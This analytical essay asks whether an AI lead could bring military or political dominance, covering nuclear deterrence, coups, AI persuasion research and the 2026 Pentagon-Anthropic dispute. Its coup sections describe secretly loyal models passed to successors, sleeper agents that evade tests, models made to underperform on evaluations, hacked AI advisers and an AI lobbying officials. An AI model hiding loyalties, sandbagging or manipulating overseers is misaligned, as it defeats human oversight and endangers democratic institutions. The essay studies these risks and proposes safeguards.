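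Fearon expects the rival's countermeasures to defeat every such scheme, unless AI can control people's minds. He is right that many of these countermeasures are cheap and don't require equally good AI. But he shows that each attack would be extremely complicated, not that it would fail. The complexity is a good reason to doubt that a leader could be sure of success.

Pimpale's scenario, set in the mid-2030s, doesn't require superintelligence. It uses known technologies that AI has made much cheaper. The attacker also has to keep overcoming the defender's countermeasures faster than the defender can invent new ones. Pimpale estimates this would take two to five years once one country had a sufficient lead. Anyone a few months ahead today would need a far higher research multiplier to make that much progress in the time available.

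*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats nuclear weapons as a way to gain time. China could use that time to improve its AI and protect its weapons, so the United States probably couldn't disarm it. Russia has a larger arsenal but very little AI industry, so it might gradually become too poor and outdated to resist pressure. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm. Assessing each country separately is more convincing than giving one answer for all of them, but the prediction about Russia seems too confident because North Korea has resisted much richer countries for decades.

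The leader's chance of overcoming deterrence depends heavily on whether the rival notices the attempt in time to respond. The rival would probably notice 100,000 interceptors or an ocean full of sensors. Winter-Levy points out that it might not notice a sudden improvement in the leader's analysis of data it already had. A secret project would therefore have its best chance with software that finds weapons using existing sensors. A company would still need a government's armed forces to act on what it found.

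Scholars and policymakers also disagree about how many surviving enemy weapons a leader would accept. Many scholars think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A reckless leader could therefore accept the risks of an AI-assisted attack long before AI made such an attack safe.

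### Betting on an attack nobody has tried

A leader would have to order this attack without having tested it as a whole. An army can test-fire a missile many times, but it can't practise destroying another country's entire nuclear force. Even a trial of the hacking software on the real command network might look like the start of a war. Simulations wouldn't help if the AI was wrong about where the rival had hidden a submarine.

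Lalwani asks how a president would react to being told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might reasonably doubt both the claim and whether an attack would destroy every weapon. Such doubt is a strong restraint in peacetime, but it may be weaker in a crisis, when the president might fear being attacked first. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that stress leaves leaders vulnerable to automation bias, and that AI systems can sound confident when they are wrong.

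The rival has to guess too, and its guess can be dangerous even if the attack would fail. In the early 1980s, Soviet officials feared an American first strike and used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk. During a NATO nuclear exercise called Able Archer in November 1983, the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear forces on higher readiness, although NATO had no plan to attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better AI to revive this kind of fear. Countries that thought they might lose their weapons would have to take more ambiguous warnings seriously and prepare to launch sooner. Some measures that protect the weapons also make accidents more likely. For example, trucks that drive faster crash more often, and a junior commander who is allowed to launch without orders may do so by mistake. A frightened rival might also attack before the leader's system was ready.

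Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that winning the AI race won't let anyone rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that if AGI threatens deterrence, everyone is in danger, including the winner.

### When only one country had the bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. No enemy could retaliate in kind, so the United States already had something like the advantage that a disarming attack is meant to give.

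The United States had very few bombs, however. Official figures put the stockpile at two at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. In mid-1948 none of the 50 was assembled, and a team of 39 people needed about two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. The country that invented the weapon took years to build a large arsenal, partly because it was demobilising and didn't treat the task as urgent.

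Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Soviet Union had also just declared war on it, and historians disagree about how much each event mattered. After that, it is hard to find a clear case in which the American nuclear monopoly made another country back down. The Soviet Union imposed communist governments on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and built its own bomb. It withdrew its troops from northern Iran in 1946, and President Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

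In June 1948 Stalin blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept up the blockade for 11 months and ended it after British and American aircraft had shown they could supply the city. Perhaps the bomb deterred him from shooting those aircraft down, but he also had good reason to avoid a conventional war with the United States.

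Even without an atomic bomb, the Soviet Union could threaten something the Americans valued, because its army might have overrun Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but did not think this would make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders were also reluctant to start another war because they didn't want to look like the aggressor and didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise attack.

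The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, much longer than any AI company's present lead, and did not achieve dominance. But a handful of bombs is much weaker than the forces Aschenbrenner describes, and a more ruthless government might have built bombs faster and used them to seek dominance. The episode is better evidence that a leader may fail to exploit an advantage than that no leader could exploit one.

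### Do nuclear threats work?

For *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that were meant to make another country give something up or change what it was doing. Nuclear powers succeeded about a fifth of the time, and other countries about a third. They conclude that nuclear weapons are useful for defending a country but bad for taking things from others. The target often doubts that a nuclear attack will happen, because it might ruin the disputed territory and turn the rest of the world against the attacker.

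One objection is that countries choose when to make threats. If a weak state gives way as soon as a nuclear power shows interest in something, the nuclear power doesn't need to threaten it, and the success never enters the data. The data would then overrepresent stubborn targets. Sechser and Fuhrmann also studied individual crises and found few convincing successes, but historians can easily miss a quiet concession.

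Other researchers have found that nuclear weapons do help. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail in crises against states without nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) covered 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that those with more warheads were more likely to get their way. The historian Francis Gavin doubts that statistics can settle the matter, since there have been so few nuclear crises and it is often hard to say who won.

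Kroenig's result offers some support for the idea that a leader could benefit from a better arsenal even if it couldn't completely disarm its rival. Sechser and Fuhrmann's results suggest that even completely disarming a country might not be enough to make it obey. Their results matter less if the leader also has robot soldiers that can occupy the country, because the leader could then take what it wanted without destroying it.

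## Could a small group use the AI to seize its own state?

Seizing its own state could be much easier for a company or faction than defeating a foreign country. Nuclear weapons can deter an invader, but they don't protect a government from its own president, generals or suppliers. The group also doesn't have to build an army, because the state already has one. It has to get some soldiers to obey and the rest to stay out of the way.

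### How coups work

In a military coup, officers remove the government by force or the threat of force. In an executive coup, a head of state who took office legally gets rid of the judges, legislators and officials who could block the leader's decisions, often over several years. Venezuela became an authoritarian state this way after decades as a democracy.

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh examined 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He argues that a military coup is a coordination game, in which everyone mainly wants to be on the same side. Officers don't want to fire on their own army, and backing the loser is extremely dangerous, so each tries to guess whom the others will support.

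A simple model shows what follows. Let c be the cost to an officer of ending up on the losing side, and d the value the officer places on keeping an oath to the government. An officer who thinks the coup will succeed with probability q should join if:

q > ½ + d ÷ 2c

An officer who cares a tenth as much about the oath as about personal safety joins once the coup seems more than 55 per cent likely to succeed, while one who cares about both equally never joins. Liking or disliking the government makes no difference, because one person's choice hardly affects who wins.

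Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. They seize radio stations and announce that the generals support them. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes another common tactic, in which plotters summon the top commanders and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and nobody objects. A tenth of the army can win this way if soldiers in the other nine tenths don't know that the rest of them also oppose the coup.

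Controlling the media isn't always enough for a coup to succeed. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz points out that Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster and CNN Turk in 2016 and still failed. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the news until loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them. In the model, those officers had a high d.

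### Why rulers need other people

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that Yoon had told them to drag the legislators out. The troops didn't do it, the legislators voted against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

A ruler needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. Such resistance can bring down a new government even after a successful coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that strong discontent forced to give way to a more democratic one.

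AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove much of this restraint. For example, robots ordered to clear the National Assembly might have done so.

### Three dangers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest account of this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think AI that is better than top human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and other skills useful for seizing power would make coups more likely in three ways, even in established democracies.

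A leader could openly replace people with AI that obeys only that leader. A president who is commander-in-chief could reasonably argue that military robots should follow presidential orders. The designers might never settle what a robot should do when such an order is illegal. This is a hard choice because generals may not want a weapon that decides for itself which orders are lawful. In a war, they might buy the robots before anyone had settled the question.

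An AI could also have a secret loyalty. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to create one, and describes how it could spread:

1. The chief executive replaces human researchers with AI systems that do as they are told.
2. The chief executive tells them to make the next model secretly loyal.
3. That model passes the loyalty on to its successors.
4. An army buys weapons that run on one of those successors.

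The army might test the weapons thoroughly and still miss a secret loyalty, because the AI could pass the tests while hiding it. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 such deception was still crude and easy to detect, and it took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. AI systems that do research could do that work without telling anyone. Davidson suggests that giving 10 per cent of the weapons a secret loyalty might be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

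Finally, a few people could have sole access to an AI far better than anyone else's. Today, many employees of an AI company can use its best models because they need them for their work. If AI takes over the research, executives could withdraw that access on security grounds. They could also have the model do badly on tests, so that outsiders underestimate it.

### Six routes to power

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI and two that update older methods:

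| Route | Who might use it | Needs automated armed forces first? |
|---|---|---|
| Order openly loyal military AI to seize power | Head of state or senior commander | Yes |
| Use secret loyalties in military AI | Head of an AI company | Yes |
| Hack military AI | Anyone with sole access to the best hacking AI | Yes |
| Secretly build a private force | Head of an AI company or head of state | No, but needs robots that can make weapons without human workers |
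| Stage an ordinary military coup with AI's help | Senior officers | No |
| Gradually remove checks on a leader's power | Head of state | No |

The routes that need automated forces are not yet possible. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so the automation wouldn't have to be complete, but no army has robots that could hold a capital city. The Pentagon's Replicator programme had trouble delivering even a few thousand drones.

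In Forethought's example of a private force, a company replaces its staff with AI, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of tiny drones, which disable key officials and patrol the capital. The company would first have to go through much of an industrial explosion. It couldn't hide the factories, though it could hide what they were for. Disabling the officials wouldn't make the army obey, because the remaining officers would have to decide that the company had won, and they would have little reason to see its chief executive as their new commander.

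An ordinary military coup needs much less. In another example, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it, and it tells every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would work better than Singh's radio station, because each officer would hear the news privately from a trusted source. Many Pentagon staff have tried chatbots for office work, but that takes far less trust than believing one about who runs the country.

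The gradual route looks closest to being possible, because it starts with someone who already has legal authority and the AI only has to be very good at the work of lawyers, analysts and campaign staff. Governments have many powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent's taxes, watch far more of the public and look for loopholes in every law that limits presidential power. Opponents could use AI to fight back in court and in elections, so the president would gain most from having a much better model than theirs.

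### Cotra's argument

Cotra is more worried about a government coming to depend on one company's AI. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, governments will need AI to find software flaws, detect fraud, filter propaganda and stop drones. If an intelligence explosion put one company far ahead, the police and the army would have to rely on that company's AI. If that AI were loyal to the chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by foreign double agents.

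Keeping several companies level would help, but Cotra sees two problems with it. A close race leaves companies less time to make their AI safe, and nobody knows how to arrange one precisely. Cotra instead proposes two rules, with a third party to check that companies follow them:

- A company must offer for sale any model that it uses internally.
- A company must train its models to obey the law instead of the company, and have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise.

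The first rule would let governments and rivals defend themselves with the same AI. But it would have forced Anthropic either to stop using Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 or to sell it to everyone before software makers had repaired the flaws it could find. Even with equal access to the model, the company that owns the data centres would have more power because it can run far more copies.

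The second rule would protect the state from a chief executive better than it would protect the public from a president, because a leader who controls the legislature and the courts can change the law or choose who interprets it. Forethought adds that some steps towards a coup, such as giving an AI a secret loyalty, may not currently be illegal.

### Can AI change people's minds?

A group might not need force if its AI could persuade people to put the group in power. Alex Kastner wrote a scenario in which the head of an AI company quietly takes over the world. The scenario originally included a military coup, but Kastner replaced it with a gradual political rise, reasoning that an AI able to defeat the army with robots could probably take power more subtly.

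*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the biggest study of AI persuasion, covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to an AI for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Those who talked to one version of GPT-4o moved nearly 12 points further than a control group. In a follow-up with an earlier group, about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

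The study also suggests that a lead in AI research would bring only a small lead in persuasion. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, and tailoring arguments to each person added less than half a point. Telling the model to use many facts helped more, though it also made the model's claims less accurate. When a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, a small model that anyone can download did as well as a much larger commercial one.

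By 2026 AI could out-persuade experts in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In one, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, picked the issues and prepared for them, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did. Its main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

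AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The conversations worked mostly on people who already supported the cause.

Voters may be harder to move. Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), describe an experiment before the 2024 election in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. About a third of the shift lasted for weeks, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

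The people in that experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. A company that wanted power would probably be less open about it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinion had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation, which people can refuse to have, moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

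A one-point shift could still matter, because if one voter in 100 changed sides, the gap between two candidates would change by two points, more than Trump's lead in Pennsylvania, Michigan or Wisconsin in 2024. But for that to happen, almost everyone would have to use the same chatbot, and people are probably more attached to a candidate than to an economic policy. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that campaigns experimented with AI text conversations before the 2026 midterms. But in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli found no evidence of large effects outside experiments.

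### Lobbying the powerful

AI 2027 depends on a different kind of persuasion. Rather than trying to convert millions of strangers in nine minutes each, Agent-5 spends months lobbying a few powerful people. These people find it so useful that losing it would feel like losing both a laptop and a best friend. It also mostly argues for things that officials already believe, such as that the AI is safe and that China is the real danger.

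No experiment has tested this, but some results make it more plausible than mass conversion. Kalla's chatbot had to argue against its users' opinions, which Agent-5 rarely does. The petition experiments suggest that AI is good at getting sympathetic people to act. Officials are also used to reading long briefings full of facts. Their staff, rivals and other lobbyists could warn them, but in the story none of these has an AI as good as Agent-5.

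A military coup would need yet another kind of persuasion, which these studies didn't measure. The plotters would have to convince soldiers that other soldiers have already changed sides, but they wouldn't have to change the soldiers' opinion of the government.

### What could stop them

Employees could refuse to help, or they could tell the press. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The company couldn't do without its staff, although they used that power to restore its leader. In AI 2027, the leak about Agent-4 leads to government oversight of OpenBrain, and employee protests stop the White House from replacing its chief executive.

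Forethought argues that AI would leave fewer employees to object. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. A plot known to 50 people then has about an 8 per cent chance of staying secret (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08), compared with 77 per cent for a plot known to five. The 5 per cent is invented, but the number of people clearly matters. The plotters are therefore most likely to be caught early on, while they still need human researchers to create the first loyal AI.

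The state's physical control over data centres is also a strong defence against a company, as long as the government realises in time what is happening and can manage without the AI it is switching off. That control does not protect against a president who commands the soldiers.

Competitors are another check. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong rivals only a month behind. Rivals that close could inspect the leader's AI for secret loyalties and sell the government an alternative. But at a high research multiplier, a month could be a large gap in capability. A government could also remove the competition by merging the companies into one national project.

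A group that seizes power also needs legitimacy, because it still depends on people to pay taxes, go to work and treat its orders as law. Forethought replies that AI workers could break a strike and that a ruler with an automated army wouldn't need public support. That would require AI to run most of the economy as well as the army. Until then, a president who gradually weakens constitutional limits while appearing to act legally has a much better chance than a company's chief executive who announces a takeover.

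### Safeguards

Forethought wants protections in place before AI can give serious help with a coup. To stop one leader from commanding an automated army, it suggests having many officers each control a small group of weapons, or requiring several officials to approve large operations. It also says the weapons should refuse illegal orders and have an off switch that works whatever the AI decides. It more tentatively suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens.

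Secret loyalties require different checks. Outside auditors would examine a model's internals, its training data and the code that produced it. Companies would give separate teams control of different stages of training and have several people review all the code. They would also keep a digital fingerprint of each finished model to detect whether anyone had altered it. Armies would buy from several suppliers that used different developers' AI, so that one disloyal model couldn't control enough weapons to win.

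To prevent exclusive access, companies would tell auditors, many of their own employees and legislators from all major parties what their internal models can do. They would also log how everyone, including senior executives, uses the models. Forethought would share strategic advice widely, give hacking abilities first to the people who protect critical systems, and have several government bodies oversee weapons research. This is more cautious than Cotra's rule that companies must sell whatever they use. A single national AI project would make the government depend on one supplier that nobody else was skilled enough to check, so Forethought also advises against it unless other dangers make it necessary.

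A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought replies that most people who might seize power are probably opportunists, who would try only if the chance arose. Other powerful people would also have reason to defend the rules, since they could be victims of a power grab.

Forethought is especially hopeful about contracts, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government that dislikes a company's terms can punish the company or buy from a less demanding one. Contracts will therefore offer little protection unless all the leading developers insist on similar terms.

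## Would the government and the public let a project convert its lead?

A company that stays within the law needs the government to let it keep an AI that might one day outmatch the state's own experts. If the state gets the AI instead, officials and voters have to let the state use it. In 2026 the American government twice used its powers against Anthropic, a leading developer, which provides some evidence about whether it would let a company keep such an AI. There is much less evidence about whether officials and voters would let the state use one.

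### What a government can do to a developer

| Lever | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The government buys AI on its own terms or stops buying it | The company may have plenty of other customers |
| Supply-chain designation | Bars a product from government systems and from contractors' work on them | The government loses the product too |
| Security clearances | Decide who may see secrets, and so who can work on classified weapons | Unclassified research can continue |
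| Export controls | Bar foreigners from a technology, even inside the United States | Officials have to know that the technology exists |
| Energy and building permits | Delay or prevent new data centres and power plants | Existing sites keep running |
| Defense Production Act | Puts government orders ahead of other customers' | It is unclear whether it could force a company to retrain a model |
| Nationalisation | The state takes over the company | Skilled staff can resign |

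A US president can't easily nationalise a company without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had needed authority from Congress. Woodrow Wilson had taken over the railways in 1917, but a law allowed him to.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's Claude was in use across the Pentagon when reports linked it to the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes reports that Anthropic had asked how the military was using Claude, and that officials began to worry the company might try to restrict them. Also in January, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic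 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the term.

On 26 February, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It objected to the weapons because Amodei thought current AI was too unreliable to run them, though he also thought they might prove critical to national defence. It considered the surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

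The Pentagon wasn't publicly known to be using any advanced AI model in an autonomous weapon, so the argument was mainly about who should decide on such uses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Amodei of wanting "to try to personally control the US Military". Some people on the other side also disliked leaving the decision to a company. A letter to Congress, quoted in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026), argued that protecting Americans' constitutional rights was Congress's job.

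### The ban and the courts

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk and announced that nobody who did business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which work for the military and rent Anthropic most of its computing power.

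That could have crippled the company, but the government couldn't defend it legally. The Turkish outlet Harici reports that a government lawyer in one of Anthropic's lawsuits told the judge they knew of no law that would let the Pentagon control contractors' unrelated business. The Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

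On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The law in that case covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. The majority pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers.

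On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed several rulings of this kind since 2018.

### Seven months to remove Claude

In March the Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to start replacing Claude in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The deadline for removing Anthropic's products from the whole department moved from 27 August to 29 September.

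Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a memo that the Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors on 9 July. The memo required them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. This was hard even for a willing contractor, because software bought from another company might rely on Claude without its users knowing.

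About a month later, the Air Force told contractors that they no longer had to remove the products immediately, according to *US AI arms race* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of reporting by The New York Times. The guidance could change again depending on the lawsuits.

The Pentagon did remove Claude from its own systems. By early October it had moved Maven, its intelligence analysis system, to other models (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, told an interviewer that the change had no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026). Palantir builds Maven, so he had a reason to play down any trouble.

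### Who had more power?

The Pentagon failed to make Anthropic give up either condition, and losing the government's business did the company little visible harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) compares the company's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, with its annualised revenue, which rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May.

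But Anthropic couldn't stop the military from getting AI elsewhere. By 1 May eight other technology companies had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI announced that its contract ruled out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. These limits may offer little protection, according to an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, because OpenAI's stated remedy for a violation was to end the contract.

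The Pentagon could drop Anthropic without losing much because the leading companies were so close in capability. It was less strict where they weren't. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, kept testing Anthropic's Mythos for both defence and attack, and one recently departed official compared giving it up completely to "unilateral disarmament". If a single company were years ahead, the government would lose much more by refusing to buy from it, and would have to consider forcing it to cooperate instead.

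### The June export order

The government's second action was much faster. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for evaluating the most advanced models. Legis1, which summarises congressional reports, notes that the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that protect computer systems.

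On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, after the company added safeguards against using the models for hacking.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, said other agencies hadn't reviewed the order beforehand and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). So one department can take the world's most advanced AI off the market in a day, even though the President has just promised not to require licences. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law to set out a fair and transparent procedure.

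An export order is more dangerous to a secret project than a supply-chain designation, because it can cut off the company's own foreign researchers from a model even if the company sells nothing. But officials could act quickly against Fable 5 because Anthropic had just released it.

### What a developer has to disclose

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models that developers use only internally. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule.

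The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in particular ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful plan to help the Pentagon dominate China wouldn't count. California would learn something about accidents and misuse from the summaries, but a company could comply without disclosing its research multiplier or how many copies of its best model it was running. The public has no right to see the summaries.

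Three months is also a long time during an intelligence explosion. With a research multiplier of 50, a company would make as much algorithmic progress between summaries as human researchers would make in more than 12 years.

The European Union's rules mostly apply when a developer puts a model on the market. Developers who sign its code of practice, published in July 2025, promise to give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Act's preamble makes an exception for models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers disagree about how far this exception goes, but a developer that wanted to keep its best model hidden could at least argue that the exception covers it.

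Officials may learn more when companies volunteer information, as they did when Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses in December. Employees can also report concerns to officials. SB 53 protects some staff who report catastrophic dangers, but not everyone who reports that their employer is becoming too powerful.

### Would voters object?

Americans were already wary of AI in 2025. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, half were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that year, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed development. These surveys don't show how much people would give up to get such rules, or whether AI would change their vote.

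The dispute with the Pentagon showed that some people would act on their views when it was easy. The day after the ban, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made its deal. This helped Anthropic, but it didn't change the government's policy. According to MeriTalk, three Democratic senators, Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff and Kirsten Gillibrand, introduced bills to restrict military AI. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models.

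Opponents of data centres have had more success, because local governments control land and water. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a huge data centre called Project Blue after residents protested about its demand for water and electricity. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits. Enough refusals like this could slow an AI company's growth, but they wouldn't affect what it did with the chips it already had.

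In AI 2027, the public pays far more attention. By the time a whistleblower exposes Agent-4, a fifth of Americans consider AI the country's most important problem. The government responds by setting up the Oversight Committee, but voters get no say in the committee's decision, and OpenBrain builds superintelligence in both endings. The events of 2026 make it look plausible that public concern would have such a limited effect, since a few officials and judges made the decisions that mattered.

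Those officials would also decide how the state used the AI. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require a person to approve each target. Hegseth can change the directive himself but must notify Congress within 30 days. Congress could write stricter limits into law or refuse to fund a weapon, but it would have more trouble controlling new software for weapons it had already paid for.

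### China

The Chinese government can discipline a company with much less resistance. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling more than $30 billion of shares, ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to help the state with intelligence work. A Chinese developer probably could not refuse the army two uses of its AI, sue the defence ministry and win in one of two courts.

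The Chinese government might still be surprised by what a developer had built. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt research and internal use. The Communist Party has other ways to find out, including its branches inside companies, but these depend on people who understand the AI and are willing to report it. Once the Party's leaders knew, they could start using the AI without persuading voters or an independent court.

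### Would Washington run the project itself?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls it an "insane proposition" that the American government would let a start-up build superintelligence. He expects the leading companies to join a national project more or less voluntarily by 2027 or 2028, and says they might work with the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Several hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide enormous sums.

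So far the government has preferred to buy AI and occasionally restrict it. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it turned to that company's competitors. The Genesis Mission comes closer to a national project. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is to use AI for science at the national laboratories, and private companies still own and develop the leading models.

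Aschenbrenner was right that officials would treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, and he could still be right about the project, because the dates he predicted haven't passed. An obvious intelligence explosion might persuade Congress very quickly. But voluntary participation looks doubtful while one of the leading companies is fighting the Pentagon in court. The administration was also divided. In September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist of Anthropic despite comments by the Commerce Secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

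A national project would settle whether a company could keep the AI. It would also give a president direct control of the AI, which would make limits on the state's use of it more important.

### Could a project move faster than consent?

Secrecy kept the American public from objecting to the atomic bomb until after it had destroyed Hiroshima. An AI developer could similarly keep its best model inside the company, report only what the rules required, and have something valuable to offer the President before most legislators knew it existed. Congress and the voters are too slow to be much of an obstacle to a lead of a few months. Judge Lin took six months to issue a final ruling on the ban, and House elections are held only every two years.

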